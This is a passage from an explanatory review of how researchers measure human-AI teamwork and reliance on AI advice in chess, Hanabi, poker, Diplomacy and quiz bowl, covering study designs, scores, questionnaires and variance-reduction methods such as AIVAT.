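An engine can also prepare for its partner's mistakes when it chooses its own moves. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) tested this in two team formats. In the tag-team format, a coin toss before each move decides whether the strong or the weak partner plays it, and the partners may not consult each other. In "hand and brain", the strong partner (the brain) names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the weak partner (the hand) chooses a move with a piece of that type.

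The weak partner was a version of Maia that imitates players rated 1100. The opposing team consisted of the same Maia and a version of Leela that the researchers put at about 3050, so the teams differed only in their strong partner. The researchers built three alternatives to Leela. One adds a search to Maia's own predictions, and another looks two half-moves ahead and allows for each player who might make them. The third is Leela retrained on 10,000 team games. The table gives their share of the points:

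| Strong partner | Tag team | Hand and brain | Tag-team version alone against Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia with search | 56.5% | 60.0% | 0.5% |
| Two-step look-ahead | 66.5% | 55–56.5% | 14.0% |
| Retrained Leela | 55.0% | 55–56% | 12.5% |
| Maia without search | 7.5% | 27.5% | 0% |

(The ranges reflect slightly different figures in the paper.)

All three alternatives made better partners than Leela, although Leela beat them easily in ordinary chess. Playing worse did not in itself make an engine a better partner, since Maia without search did badly in both formats. An organiser who ranks AI teammates by their solo results could therefore recommend the wrong one.

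In the tag-team games, the look-ahead engine lost an average of 1.37 percentage points of winning chances on each of its own moves, compared with 1.16 for Leela. But its weak partner lost only 3.37 points per move, while Leela's lost 4.21, so the improvement in the partner's moves was four times as large as the engine's extra loss on its own.

Much of this gain came from setting traps for the weak player on the other side. A version of the look-ahead engine designed only to provoke the opponents' mistakes scored 62.5 per cent, and one designed only to help its partner scored 57.0 per cent. A team's score in this format therefore reflects both cooperation with the partner and exploitation of the opponents. To measure cooperation alone, researchers could use opponents without a weak member or, as in this study, report the partner's errors separately.

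The engines' skill as partners was also partly specific to Maia. When Hamade and colleagues paired the look-ahead engine with 23 programs that each imitated a particular human player, its median score fell to 53.3 per cent, though it still scored significantly above 50 per cent with 18 of them. It scored only 44 per cent with a weakened Stockfish that was about as strong as Maia but played very differently. An engine tuned to a simulated human may therefore lose much of its advantage with a person who makes different kinds of mistakes.

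### Partners who can refuse help

Every player in these experiments was a program except the 20 club players, and even they could not reject advice, because their games began after the recommended move. The results show how much a team could gain if its members followed a given rule, but not whether people would follow it.

Real players often don't follow advice. Lancaster University's *Why don’t we listen to experts?* describes an experiment by Renaud Foucart and Maya Jalloul in which most chess players kept their first idea after receiving advice. Weaker players lost the most by ignoring it, while the strongest were the most likely to follow advice that would help them. In Narayanan and colleagues' simulations, weaker players also benefited most from adjusted advice, but much of that benefit could disappear if players were free to refuse it. The loss could be especially large under rules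 that give advice only when the recommended move is much better than the one the player would choose, because that move may look wrong to the player.

In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (Nargund, Caetano and colleagues, 2025), 21 players rated from 400 to 2200 played hand and brain with a version of Maia rated 1500. Before each move, they decided whether to choose the type of piece and let Maia choose the move, or let Maia choose the type of piece and choose the move themselves. They changed roles on 405 of 1,167 moves. Several players chose the piece to limit the damage Maia could do. One participant started doing this after a Maia move lost a knight, and another came to believe that Maia was playing badly on purpose.

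Moves after a change of role were worse, with an expected loss about 29 per cent higher by Stockfish's evaluation. But players may have switched when they were already confused, so this does not show that changing roles caused the mistakes. The teams scored 71 per cent of the points against programs rated close to the human player, with 13 wins, four draws and four losses. But neither the humans nor Maia played those opponents alone, so the result cannot establish even augmentation. A partner rated 1500 would probably help a player rated 400 and hold back one rated 2200.

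Experiments that measure both the choice and its value are rare. Ciancarini and Pareschi found that only seven of the 84 recent groups of chess studies they surveyed evaluated how well humans and AI do together. Their category for these seven does not separate augmentation from complementarity. They list reliance and delegation among the open questions.

Narayanan and colleagues could extend their human experiment to cover reliance on advice by using the coin toss proposed above for quiz bowl bonuses. Players would choose a move before and after seeing the advice, and the toss would decide which of the two was played. The difference in results between the first and second choices would show how much the advice helped the players. A test of complementarity would also need the AI's own results from the same positions.

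## Measuring cooperation in Hanabi by score and by opinion

In chess, researchers can measure the AI's solo score by letting it choose every move. Hanabi requires a partner, so the two solo scores in the formula for complementarity don't exist. Hanabi also has no opponent to rate the players against, so researchers have to compare whole pairs.

### Three substitutes for a solo score

Comparing a mixed pair with two humans comes closest to testing augmentation, because it shows whether replacing one human with an AI raises the score. The result depends heavily on which humans the researcher picks. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) reports an average of 17 points for pairs on hanab.live, a site for online play. In *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, Fukushima and Puphal (2026) use two sets of games. The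 first contains 425 completed games from the same site and averages 18.5 points, while the second, selected partly by score, averages above 23. A mixed pair that scored 20 would beat the first two averages but not the third. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) also reports that online players often abandon a game once a perfect score is out of reach, which biases any average of finished games.

Human scores also depend on how well the partners know each other's habits. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) reports an experiment in which people played under random usernames and the AI systems varied their response times to hide their identity. Two AI systems outscored human experts when playing with a wide range of strangers. The experts, who had all played for more than 500 hours, did better than the AIs when their partner was another expert, although there were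 few games of each kind. A fair comparison therefore gives the human and the AI the same unfamiliar partners.

The stricter test, which corresponds to complementarity, also compares the mixed pair with two AIs. The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* cites an AI that averages 24.61 out of 25 with a copy of itself, so a mixed pair could beat that average by at most 0.39 points. Almost every mixed pair will fail this test, but failing is only weak evidence of poor cooperation, because the two copies share signals that no human partner knows.

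A researcher can also pair the same person with several AIs. This controls for the person's skill and shows which AI is the best partner, but not whether any of them is better than a human partner. Scores still depend on the deal, since some shuffles make a perfect score of 25 impossible.

### Why an AI can fail with a stranger

Developers often train Hanabi agents by self-play, in which an agent plays millions of games with copies of itself. The copies can settle on any signal that works for them. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of hinting "blue" to make the partner play the leftmost card. If a person hinted "blue" to protect a valuable blue card, such an agent would play its leftmost card instead, and the team might lose a life.

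If the agents use all five colours to indicate the five positions in a two-player hand, they can match colours to positions in 120 ways, all equally good. Two agents that trained separately would have only a 1 in 120 chance of choosing the same one. This is why an agent's score with its copy says so little about its score with anyone else, as published averages for two-player games show:

| Agent | With its copy | With separately trained AIs | With people |
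|---|---|---|---|
| ACHA | 22.7 | 1.0 | Not tested |
| SAD | 24.0 | 3.0 | Not tested |
| SAD with an extra training task | 24.0 | 21.1 | 9.2 |
| Other-play | 24.1 | 22.5 | 15.8 |

Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) compiled these figures in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, and they warn that test conditions varied. The third agent does well with separately trained AIs but badly with people, so even a test with unfamiliar AIs can mislead if all the AIs learned by the same method.

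### Other-play and off-belief learning

Other-play, the method behind the last row, discourages signals that depend on an arbitrary choice. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) explain it in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* with a game in which two strangers each pick one of ten levers and score only if they pick the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Partners who train together can agree on one of the nine and score 1. Strangers cannot tell those nine apart, so if both choose among them at random, they match one time in nine and score 0.11 on average. They do much better by choosing the tenth lever, which both can identify.

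Other-play trains an agent to maximise

average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all relabellings φ

Here π₁ and π₂ are the partners' strategies, J is their expected score, and φ renames things that are interchangeable under the rules, which in Hanabi are the colours. During training, the partners see the colours under different random names, so a code that ties blue to the leftmost card stops working.

Other-play agents can still develop signals based on numbers, which are not interchangeable because each stack runs from 1 to 5. According to *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022), these agents tend to hint a card's number to mean "play this", and the partner often plays the card without knowing its colour. Siu and colleagues mention other-play agents that use a colour hint to tell the partner to discard the fifth card. Renaming the colours cannot prevent this if a hint of any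 colour means the same thing.

Off-belief learning starts from the literal meaning of hints instead. As Fukushima and Puphal describe it, the agent trains as if a player with a fixed base strategy had made all past moves. At level 1, this strategy is to move at random. A random player's hint implies nothing beyond its literal content, so the agent learns to use only that content. At level 2, the agent assumes that a level-1 player made the past moves. Such a player picks useful hints, so the agent can infer, for example, that a hinted card is probably worth playing. Each further level builds on the one below. This method leaves much less room for arbitrary codes, but the agent can still learn that a hint can imply more than it states.

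### The better score and the preferred partner

Siu and colleagues tested whether people would also like an agent designed for unfamiliar partners. They compared this other-play agent with SmartBot, which follows handwritten rules. Each of 29 adults played three games with one agent and then three with the other, without knowing which was which. The order of the agents varied. The researchers expected the other-play agent to score higher and be more popular.

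Scores with the two agents did not differ significantly, but participants clearly preferred SmartBot. They also trusted it more, understood it better and considered it the better player. With 29 people, the study could have missed a moderate difference in score, so it doesn't establish that the agents were equally good partners. The preference was strongest among the 19 participants who rated themselves as experienced. They judged other-play much more harshly than the novices did, while both groups rated SmartBot about the same.

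Three people reached 24 points in a game with other-play. Their totals over three games were 57, 68 and 70 with other-play, against 28, 48 and 35 with SmartBot, yet all three gave the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. A researcher choosing an AI partner for them would have picked other-play by score and SmartBot by opinion.

Participants' ratings of how well the team had played were weakly correlated with the score, with correlations of about 0.28. Their ratings of their own play and the agent's play had no significant correlation with the score, so those ratings can't replace the missing solo scores.

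Answers about effort were also hard to interpret. Participants were split on which agent demanded more mental work, and their comments suggest that some found other-play undemanding because they had stopped trying to cooperate with it. One complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away." A low workload rating, normally a point in an agent's favour, could therefore mean that the person had given up.

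*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, a follow-up study of 241 people by four of the same researchers, tested which measures of an agent predict people's opinions of it. The researchers first measured a range of agents without humans, using the agents' scores and several measures from information theory and game theory. Some of these measures, including how well the agent teamed with other AIs, predicted people's preferences better than the final score of the human and the AI did.

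Developers can therefore learn something about people's preferences by testing an agent only with other AIs. But the agent may score lower with people than it does in these tests. SAD with the extra training task averaged 21.1 points with separately trained AIs but only 9.2 with people.

The preference for SmartBot in 2021 may not hold against other learned agents, because that study tested only one. Siu and colleagues note that a person would have to watch the other-play agent for a long time to understand some of its conventions, such as the colour hint that means "discard the fifth card". Such conventions may explain the preference better than the fact that the agent learned the game by training.

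### A questionnaire for cooperation

If score and opinion differ this much, researchers need a reliable way to measure opinion too. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026) introduces two questionnaires that people can answer about either a human or an AI partner. The Perceived Cooperativity Scale has 14 items, such as whether the partner made clear what it wanted to achieve. The Teaming Perception Scale has nine items, three each on the team as a whole, the partner's contribution and the respondent's own contribution.

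In their Hanabi study, 94 students played two games each with another person, a rule-based agent called Piers and a learned agent called Rainbow. They then rated each partner from 1 to 6:

| Average rating | Human | Rule-based | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived cooperativity | 4.1 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| Teaming perception, all items | 4.5 | 4.3 | 3.3 |
| Team as a whole | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| Partner's contribution | 4.4 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
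| Own contribution | 4.5 | 4.7 | 4.6 |

Participants rated the learned agent far below the other two partners on both scales. They rated the human slightly but significantly higher than the rule-based agent on cooperativity, and not significantly higher on teaming. Participants found out whether their partner was human or artificial after the games but before rating it, so the comparison between the human and the rule-based agent may partly reflect their attitudes to AI. Knowing this cannot explain the difference between the two agents' ratings, because both were artificial.

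Rainbow was not a strong representative of learned agents. It had trained with Piers, and *Behavioral Evaluation of Hanabi Rainbow DQN Agents and Rule-Based Agents* (Canaan, Gao and colleagues, 2020) found that most agents trained this way play well only with the partners they trained with. The result shows that the questionnaires can detect a poor partner, but it doesn't show how people would rate the best learned agents.

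People rated their own contribution about equally with all three partners, so including these items in the total hides part of the difference between partners. The human partner's lead over the learned agent averages 1.95 points on the other six items, but 1.2 on the whole scale. Attig and colleagues suggest that people tend to see themselves as cooperative, and that Hanabi leaves them little choice about whether to cooperate. The items about people's own contribution were more consistent with each other in a separate study, in which 182 people checked facts with a language-model chatbot and could decide how much to involve it.

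The researchers leave it to future work to link the ratings to objective performance. Until someone does, a high rating shows that a person felt the cooperation was good, but not that the pair played well.

### Testing agents on imitation humans

Studies with people are slow and hard to repeat, so the *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* replaces the human with a proxy, a program that imitates human play. The researchers trained networks, called clones, to predict people's moves in 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from hanab.live. The clones often failed in unfamiliar positions. Playing with copies of themselves, they scored zero in 11 to 18 per cent of two-player games and in 66 to 76 per cent of three-player games. The researchers then trained them further by self-play, with a penalty for departing from the original clone's moves. The resulting proxies scored zero in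 less than half a per cent of games.

This extra strength made the proxies play slightly less like people. The two-player proxies correctly predicted people's moves 63 per cent of the time in games they had not seen, compared with 66 and 71 per cent for the original clones. They still gave hints about as often as people did.

Entrants register their experiment in advance and get a single run of 1,000 games, which makes it hard to tune an agent to the proxies. The first two-player results included these:

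| The proxy's partner | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 21.04 | 22 |
| Agent trained to partner a clone | 19.41 | 20 |
| Other-play | 13.91 | 19 |
| Ordinary self-play | 10.16 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-R1, given the site's conventions | 9.91 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, given only the game state | 5.43 | 0 |
| Clone trained on the small public dataset | 2.12 | 0 |

Off-belief learning came first without using any human games. The clone came last even though it predicted human moves better than any other entrant, so predicting a person's moves well is evidently not enough to make a good partner.

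Some means are far below the medians because the challenge scores a game as zero after a third mistake. If other-play averaged about 19 in the games it completed, roughly a quarter of its games must have ended in zero. The effect is even clearer for DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025 with no special training for Hanabi. With the conventions in its prompt, it averaged 9.91 but scored zero in at least half its games, so it must have averaged about 20 or more in the rest. Its mean therefore combines games in which it cooperated well with games in which it failed completely. In three-player games, where there was no off-belief agent to compare it with, it averaged 14.62 and beat every other entrant. The researchers ran only 100 games with it, and language models have improved greatly since, so these results are a poor guide to what current models can do.

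The ranking also depends on whose play the proxies imitate. All the games came from a community that teaches its members a shared set of conventions, so an agent that suits the proxies may not suit a beginner. The proxies also don't learn from one game to the next, whereas the people in Siu and colleagues' study scored higher in their second set of games than in their first. The challenge's researchers say the ultimate check is to have people play with the proxies, and they leave this to future work.

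### What a player's response to a hint reveals

A game record contains every hint and every response, so it may be useful for studying reliance. Suppose the red stack has reached 2, no other stack has, and the AI hints "3" about one card in the human's hand. Taken literally, the hint leaves five possible colours, and only a red 3 can be played, so playing the card has about an 80 per cent chance of losing a life. A human who plays it anyway is trusting that the AI hinted it for a reason.

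If the human keeps the card instead, the record doesn't show why. The human may have misread the hint as "save this card", or may have understood it as a request to play but doubted the AI's judgement. Both look like under-reliance. Playing the wrong card is just as ambiguous, because the human may have trusted a bad hint or misread a good one.

Fukushima and Puphal measure how far successful play depends on such implied meanings. For every card played, a program calculates the chance of failure from the literal hints and the visible cards. The "convention gap" is the average predicted failure rate minus the actual rate. If ten plays each had a 40 per cent chance of failing and only one failed, the gap would be 30 percentage points.

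In games between humans, the gap was 26.2 points. Between off-belief agents, it rose from 1.6 points at level 1 to 21.7 at level 5. The humans got more from implied meanings than the level-5 agents but scored lower, averaging 18.52 points per game against the agents' 24.16. The humans' gap was larger mostly because of rare cases in which a hint about one card means the partner should play another. When such a hint named a colour, the gap was 61 points for humans and 14 for level-5 agents. If a person gave an off-belief agent this kind of hint, the agent would probably respond wrongly or not at all, and the person might think the AI was ignoring good information.

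However, the measure cannot separate trust from understanding. A pair can have a large gap because one partner hints only playable cards and the other plays every hinted card. The gap also includes only played cards, so it misses cases where a player misreads or distrusts a hint and holds the card.

A questionnaire given after a game covers too many decisions to explain why a player held a particular card, even if it asks about trust and understanding separately, as Siu and colleagues did. A researcher could instead pause the game after a few randomly chosen hints and ask what the player thinks the partner wants and how likely the card is to be playable. If the player recognises a request to play the card but thinks it is unlikely to be playable, the problem is distrust. If the player thinks the AI wanted the card saved, trusting the AI more would not help, and the designer should make its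 hints clearer. The pauses might make players think harder than usual, so some pairs should play without them for comparison.

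## Separating skill from luck in poker

Unlike Hanabi, two-player poker would let a researcher measure a human, an AI and the two together on the same task. As of early December 2026, however, no published experiment appears to have put a human and a poker AI on the same side, either as player and adviser or as partners. Such an experiment could use poker researchers' methods for reducing the effect of luck.

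### Why there are no mixed teams to study

In the closest published work, AI helps people before they play. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) quotes Noam Brown, co-creator of Libratus, a program that beat top professionals in 2017, as later saying that professionals "all use bots as training tools". *Most Important Fundamental Rule of Poker Strategy* (Ganzfried and Chiswick, 2019) used machine learning to turn AI strategies stored in massive files into a simple rule that people could apply themselves. Neither source covers how players respond to advice during a hand. Research on partners doesn't include humans. *A Marriage between Adversarial Team Games and 2-player Games* (2022) tests algorithms for two or three players who collude against another in very small versions of poker.

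Tournament rules forbid mixed teams. The rules of the Poker TDA (2026), a trade association for poker tournaments, require "one player to a hand" and forbid players to use strategy data from another person or source. They also ban technology that could give outside help, "including AI agents", unless the tournament director authorises it. A human and an AI with separate seats at the same table would be colluding against the other players whenever they shared information or went easy on each other.

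Organisers have recently tightened these rules. At the 2024 World Series of Poker, one finalist often looked at a laptop used by the developer of a poker training app. The magazine Card Player notes that it is unclear what the laptop displayed. In 2025, the series banned electronic assistance and coaching during play (Las Vegas Review-Journal). The website GGPoker responded to a cheating scandal by banning all third-party software (PokerNews, *Online Poker Players on GGPoker Can No Longer Use a HUD*, 2026). The ban was due to take effect on 1 December (Miller, *GGPoker's Dec. 1 third-party tool ban*, 2026).

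These rules explain why there are no tournament records of mixed teams, but they do not apply in a laboratory. A researcher could let a person consult an AI while playing against a program, and nobody would be cheated. The bigger obstacle there is probably the number of hands needed.

### How many hands it takes to detect a small gain

Poker players often measure results in big blinds. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand. Suppose AI advice improves a player's average result by 0.05 big blinds per hand. That would be a valuable gain, since players regard winning 0.1 per hand as immense. Suppose also that the results of single hands have a standard deviation of 10 big blinds, which is a measure of how widely they spread around the average. After n hands, the standard error, or typical error of the measured average, is

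Standard error = 10 ÷ √n

The standard error of the average winnings per hand is 0.1 after 10,000 hands, twice the gain the researcher is looking for. Reducing it to 0.025, half the gain, takes 160,000 hands, or 640 hours of play at 250 hands an hour.

With 160,000 hands, a researcher would have only about a 50 per cent chance of a significant result at the usual 5 per cent level. An 80 per cent chance would take about 314,000 hands. Both figures assume that the researcher already knows exactly how well the player does without advice. If the researcher has to measure that too, the standard error of the difference falls to 0.025 only after 320,000 hands with advice and another 320,000 without.

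In a 2015 match, four professionals played 80,000 hands over seven days against the program Claudico, which lost by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands. Professionals consider that a huge margin, but *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) describes the result as only on the edge of statistical significance.

### Playing the same cards from both sides

One way to reduce luck is to deal the same cards twice, with the hands swapped. In a duplicate match, two human teammates play copies of the same program at separate tables. If the first human gets a pair of aces against the program's pair of kings, the second gets the kings against the aces. The organisers add the teammates' results. If both tables play the hand identically, one teammate wins what the other loses and the total is zero, however lopsided the cards were.

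The University of Alberta's *The First Man-Machine Poker Championship* describes a match of this kind held in July 2007. The professionals Phil Laak and Ali Eslami played four sessions of about 500 duplicate hands against the university's program, Polaris. The game was limit hold'em, in which the rules fix the size of each bet, here at $10 or $20.

| Session | Eslami | Laak | Human team |
|---|---|---|---|
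| 1 | +$395 | −$465 | −$70 (counted as a draw) |
| 2 | −$2,495 | +$1,570 | −$925 |
| 3 | −$635 | +$1,455 | +$820 |
| 4 | +$460 | +$110 | +$570 |
| Total | −$2,275 | +$2,670 | +$395 |

In the second session, Laak had the best result of either human in the match, but his team lost. At the other table, Polaris played the same cards as Laak and won $925 more. Anyone who watched only Laak's table would have concluded that he was far stronger than Polaris.

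The humans' final lead of $395 was about 10 cents per hand. The University of Alberta found no statistically significant difference in skill, and its later analysis suggested that Polaris may have made slightly better decisions overall. According to the organisers, one or two hands could account for the whole lead if Polaris folded where the human with the same cards played on. Duplicate dealing can't cancel the luck in such a hand, because the cards dealt after the fold affect only one table.

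The organisers also removed a hand that Laak had folded by mistake. This was courteous, but slips are part of a human's contribution to a mixed team. Researchers should decide before play whether to count them, because excluding only the human's slips would make the team look better.

The same format would suit mixed teams. Two people with the same AI adviser could take opposite sides of each deal against a program, and researchers could compare their combined result with that of two people without advice.

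### Subtracting luck after the game

AIVAT, short for "action-informed value assessment tool", corrects the result of each hand after play. It needs a value function, which estimates how much a player can expect to win from any point in a hand. For each card dealt, the correction is

Correction = average estimated value over all the cards that could have come − estimated value after the card that did come

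Suppose a team has one card to come. The value function estimates that the team will win 30 chips if the card is a heart, which has a 20 per cent chance, and lose 10 otherwise, for an average of −2. The correction is this average minus the estimate for the card that comes, so it is −2 − 30 = −32 for a heart and −2 + 10 = +8 otherwise. If the team actually wins 34 chips with a heart and loses 9 without one, its corrected results are 34 − 32 = +2 and −9 + 8 = −1. The raw and corrected results both average −0.4, but the corrected ones are only 3 chips apart instead of 43.

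The estimates do not have to be accurate, because the corrections always average zero. If the estimates had been +10 and −10, the corrected results would have been +18 and −5, which still average −0.4 but vary more. A poor value function therefore makes AIVAT less useful but does not favour either side.

AIVAT also corrects for luck in a program's own play. Good poker players vary their actions at random to stay unpredictable, and a researcher who knows the program's probabilities can treat its choices as chance events, like dealt cards. AIVAT also averages over all the private cards the program could have held, weighted by how likely the program was to take the same actions with each. It requires only one side's strategy, so researchers can use it when a human team, whose strategy nobody knows, plays against a known program.

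Burch and colleagues tested the method on a million hands of two-player no-limit hold'em, in which players can bet any amount up to all their chips. It reduced the standard deviation by 68 per cent, from about 13 big blinds to 4. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) notes that the method worked even better for the program DeepStack. *PokerSkill* (2026), which tests language models at poker, used a version that reduced the variance, the square of the standard deviation, about 30-fold.

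The number of hands needed falls with the square of the spread. In the example with a gain of 0.05 big blinds, the savings would be:

| Correction | Cut in standard deviation | Hands for a standard error of 0.025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 160,000 |
| Dealt cards only | 18% | 108,000 |
| Dealt cards and the program's possible private cards | 39% | 60,000 |
| AIVAT, as first tested | 68% | 16,400 |
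| AIVAT, as used in *PokerSkill* | 82% | 5,300 |

At 250 hands an hour, the first version of AIVAT would reduce the playing time needed from 640 hours to about 66. If the team played against people instead of a program, a researcher could usually correct only for the dealt cards and would save much less time.

The correction can also change the conclusion. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (Kim and Sandholm, 2026) reports that Pluribus, a program that played against five professionals at a time, lost chips overall, but that AIVAT showed it was the better player. The paper also shows how easily a researcher could abuse the method. Kim and Sandholm fitted the value function to the Pluribus results and made all 14 players appear to win more than 2 big blinds per hand, which is impossible because one player's gain is another's loss. With other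 fitted functions, they made the same player look like a certain winner or a certain loser. The corrections are guaranteed to average zero only if the researcher fixes the value function before seeing the results.

Kim and Sandholm also found that giving less weight to uncertain estimates reduced the number of hands needed by up to a further 43 per cent. This weighting can introduce bias, so researchers should also report the ordinary AIVAT result.

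### A test of advice in poker

A sound test would compare humans alone, an AI alone and humans advised by the AI, all playing the same deals against the same program. People might remember a deal, so each deal should go to one person with advice and a different person without it. If everyone plays a random half of their hands with advice, differences in skill should even out. The AI needs few resources to play its share, so the test would mostly take up human time.

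Using the same deals in every condition reduces the number of hands needed, because good cards help in every condition. If results on the same deal have a correlation of 0.5, the number needed per condition falls from 320,000 to 160,000. AIVAT removes much of the same luck, so the reductions from the two methods do not simply multiply.

The opponent should also have weaknesses that the AI does not fully exploit, so that a human who notices them has a chance to improve the team's results. Ganzfried and Chiswick explain that the strongest programs approximate an equilibrium strategy. In two-player poker with alternating positions, nobody can beat a perfect version of this strategy on average. If the opponent played it, the best possible team could only break even, and an AI adviser with the same strategy would break even alone, so complementarity would be impossible.

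Players should also record a choice before they see the advice, as quiz teams do on bonuses. Researchers can then tell whether the advice changed that decision, but they still need hands played without advice to measure how well the person plays a whole hand alone. This is because a player who would have folded but calls on the AI's advice then faces decisions that would never have come up without it.

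Researchers could pay players based on their corrected results instead of the chips they win, so that luck affects their pay less. This should not distort their play because, as Burch and colleagues point out, players can't improve an unbiased estimate of their results by adapting their play to it.

### Good decisions that lose

To calculate reliance, researchers also have to judge whether the advice was right. They can check quiz bowl advice against the correct answer, but the result of a poker hand isn't a reliable test because players often lose after following good advice.

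Suppose that on the last round of betting, the pot holds 100 chips and the program bets another 50. The player can fold or pay 50 to call, with no further betting. Given how the program plays, there is a 40 per cent chance that it is bluffing and the player will win. A call then gains 150 chips with a probability of 0.4 and loses 50 with a probability of 0.6:

Value of calling = 0.4 × 150 − 0.6 × 50 = +30 chips

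Folding from this point is worth zero, so the AI is right to advise a call, even though the call will lose more often than it wins. If the situation comes up 1,000 times and the player's first choice is always to fold, a player who always follows the advice gains about 30,000 chips. But a researcher who judged each decision by its outcome would record about 600 cases of over-reliance. A player who always refused the advice would seem to be right those 600 times, and the researcher would record only 400 cases of under-reliance. More hands would not correct this, because the method scores choices by how often they win instead of how many chips they gain overall.

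Judging the call by the program's actual cards would be equally misleading, because the player could not see them. The fair standard is the call's average result over all the hands with which the program would have bet this way. AIVAT uses this average, so it credits the player with 30 chips for every call, whether or not the program was bluffing.

Researchers should therefore score each decision by the expected chips it gains or loses. Counting how often players agree with the AI would be too crude, because a good strategy sometimes requires choosing at random between actions of equal value. A player who calls when the AI suggests a raise has not made an error if both actions are worth the same. The estimates used for scoring must also come from a source other than the AI. If researchers use the AI's own estimates, its advice will always look correct, and a human who corrects one of its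 mistakes will be marked down.

Players may make the same error as the researcher and lose faith in good advice after an unlucky hand. *Knowing When to Pass*, a study of AI advice on risky decisions, notes that people tend to underuse such advice, especially when outcomes are uncertain. Researchers can use poker to test whether bad luck contributes to this. Among players who called on the AI's advice in the situation above, chance alone determines who wins. If those who lost follow the AI less often on later hands than those who won, the outcome must have changed how much they rely on it, because the advice was equally good for everyone.

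## Judging whether a game measures appropriate reliance

A researcher can remove most of the luck from a score and still measure the wrong thing. A quiz team that adopts 94 per cent of the correct AI answers it needs may be good at judging advice, or it may have few answers of its own and accept whatever the AI offers. Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures what it is meant to measure. To judge whether a score measures appropriate reliance, a researcher has to consider which behaviours affect it, whether other experiments have produced similar results, and whether the result would hold with different people, tasks and AI systems.

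### Influence without adoption

Most reliance scores count how often people adopt an AI's suggestion. A study of the board game Diplomacy suggests that this count can miss much of the AI's influence. In Diplomacy, seven players negotiate, write their moves in secret and reveal them at the same time. *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues, 2024) tested an adviser called Pholus, which was built from Cicero, an AI that plays Diplomacy and negotiates in ordinary language. Forty-one people played in 12 games. On each turn, the researchers randomly gave each player suggested moves, suggested messages to other players, both, or neither.

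| Suggestions accepted | Novices | Experienced players |
|---|---|---|
| Moves | 32.6% | 6.4% |
| Messages | 6.3% | 3.4% |

The experienced players seem to have used Pholus more than these low rates indicate. Players gained slightly fewer points on turns without advice and did best when they received both kinds. They also used suggestions without accepting them as written. For example, when Pholus proposed the message "bounce in Galicia again?", one player sent "Do you want to bounce in Galicia again?"

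Gu and colleagues conclude that reading advice can help even when players do not follow it. The random assignment is good evidence that advice helped on average. But the study compared turns with and without advice, not accepted and rejected suggestions, so the accepted ones could account for much of the gain. The effect was also small, and suggested messages alone were associated with worse results. Novices' initial moves matched 80 per cent of those suggested by Pholus, the adviser, but this is hard to interpret because Pholus took the players' own moves and messages into account. Its suggestions may have followed what the players were already doing.

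The same problem arises in quiz bowl. Gor and colleagues report that 7.7 per cent of final answers differed from both AI answers. An adoption rate counts all of these as the humans' own, even if an AI's explanation supplied the missing clue. If advice changes 16 of 100 decisions, six because the player adopts a suggestion and ten because it prompts a different idea, the adoption rate is 6 per cent. Hiding the advice on randomly chosen questions and comparing results with and without it would capture the effect of all 16 changes.

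Adoption is still a good record of which answer a team chose, and games record it unusually well. But researchers disagree on what to call the choice. If a person starts with a wrong answer and switches to the AI's right one, Schemmer and colleagues would count this as correct reliance on the AI. Two of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used a scheme focused on whether technology dominates the decision-maker, under which the same switch counts as "beneficial over-reliance". Rates of over-reliance from two papers may therefore measure different things.

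### What complementarity can be evidence for

*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* examines what other people, such as a patient whose doctor consulted an AI, are entitled to believe if a team outscores both its members. It starts from reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually gets things right. On this view, past complementarity is evidence that a particular way of combining a human and an AI is reliable for a particular task.

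Complementarity is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliability. If an AI never makes a mistake, no team can outscore it, but a person who always follows it is perfectly reliable. And if a human is right 15 per cent of the time, an AI 20 per cent and the team 25 per cent, the team achieves complementarity but is still usually wrong. A patient would also want to know whether anyone had tested the process under realistic conditions, trained their doctor to use it and checked it again after each update.

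The paper also proposes subtracting the cost of teamwork from the gain:

Net gain = complementarity gain − λ × cost

Here λ is the smallest improvement per unit of cost that an institution considers worthwhile. Suppose three people each spend an extra 30 seconds on each of 100 questions and get four more right than the AI would alone. Together they spend an extra 2.5 hours, or about 38 minutes per additional right answer. That time doesn't matter in a tournament, where people play for pleasure, but it might be too much for a forensic laboratory with a backlog of cases.

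Games provide good evidence of this kind because their rules fix how the human and the AI interact, and organisers can repeat the same arrangement many times. But this argument assumes that the AI also stays the same. The 2025 quiz teams changed AI teammates between rounds, so their 81.7 per cent accuracy is an average over many combinations. It is better evidence for teams like these in general than for any particular pairing.

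### Why quiz bowl looks better than most experiments

Other experiments are much less encouraging. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured humans alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations scored 0.64 standard deviations above humans alone, but 0.23 below whichever of humans or AI did better alone.

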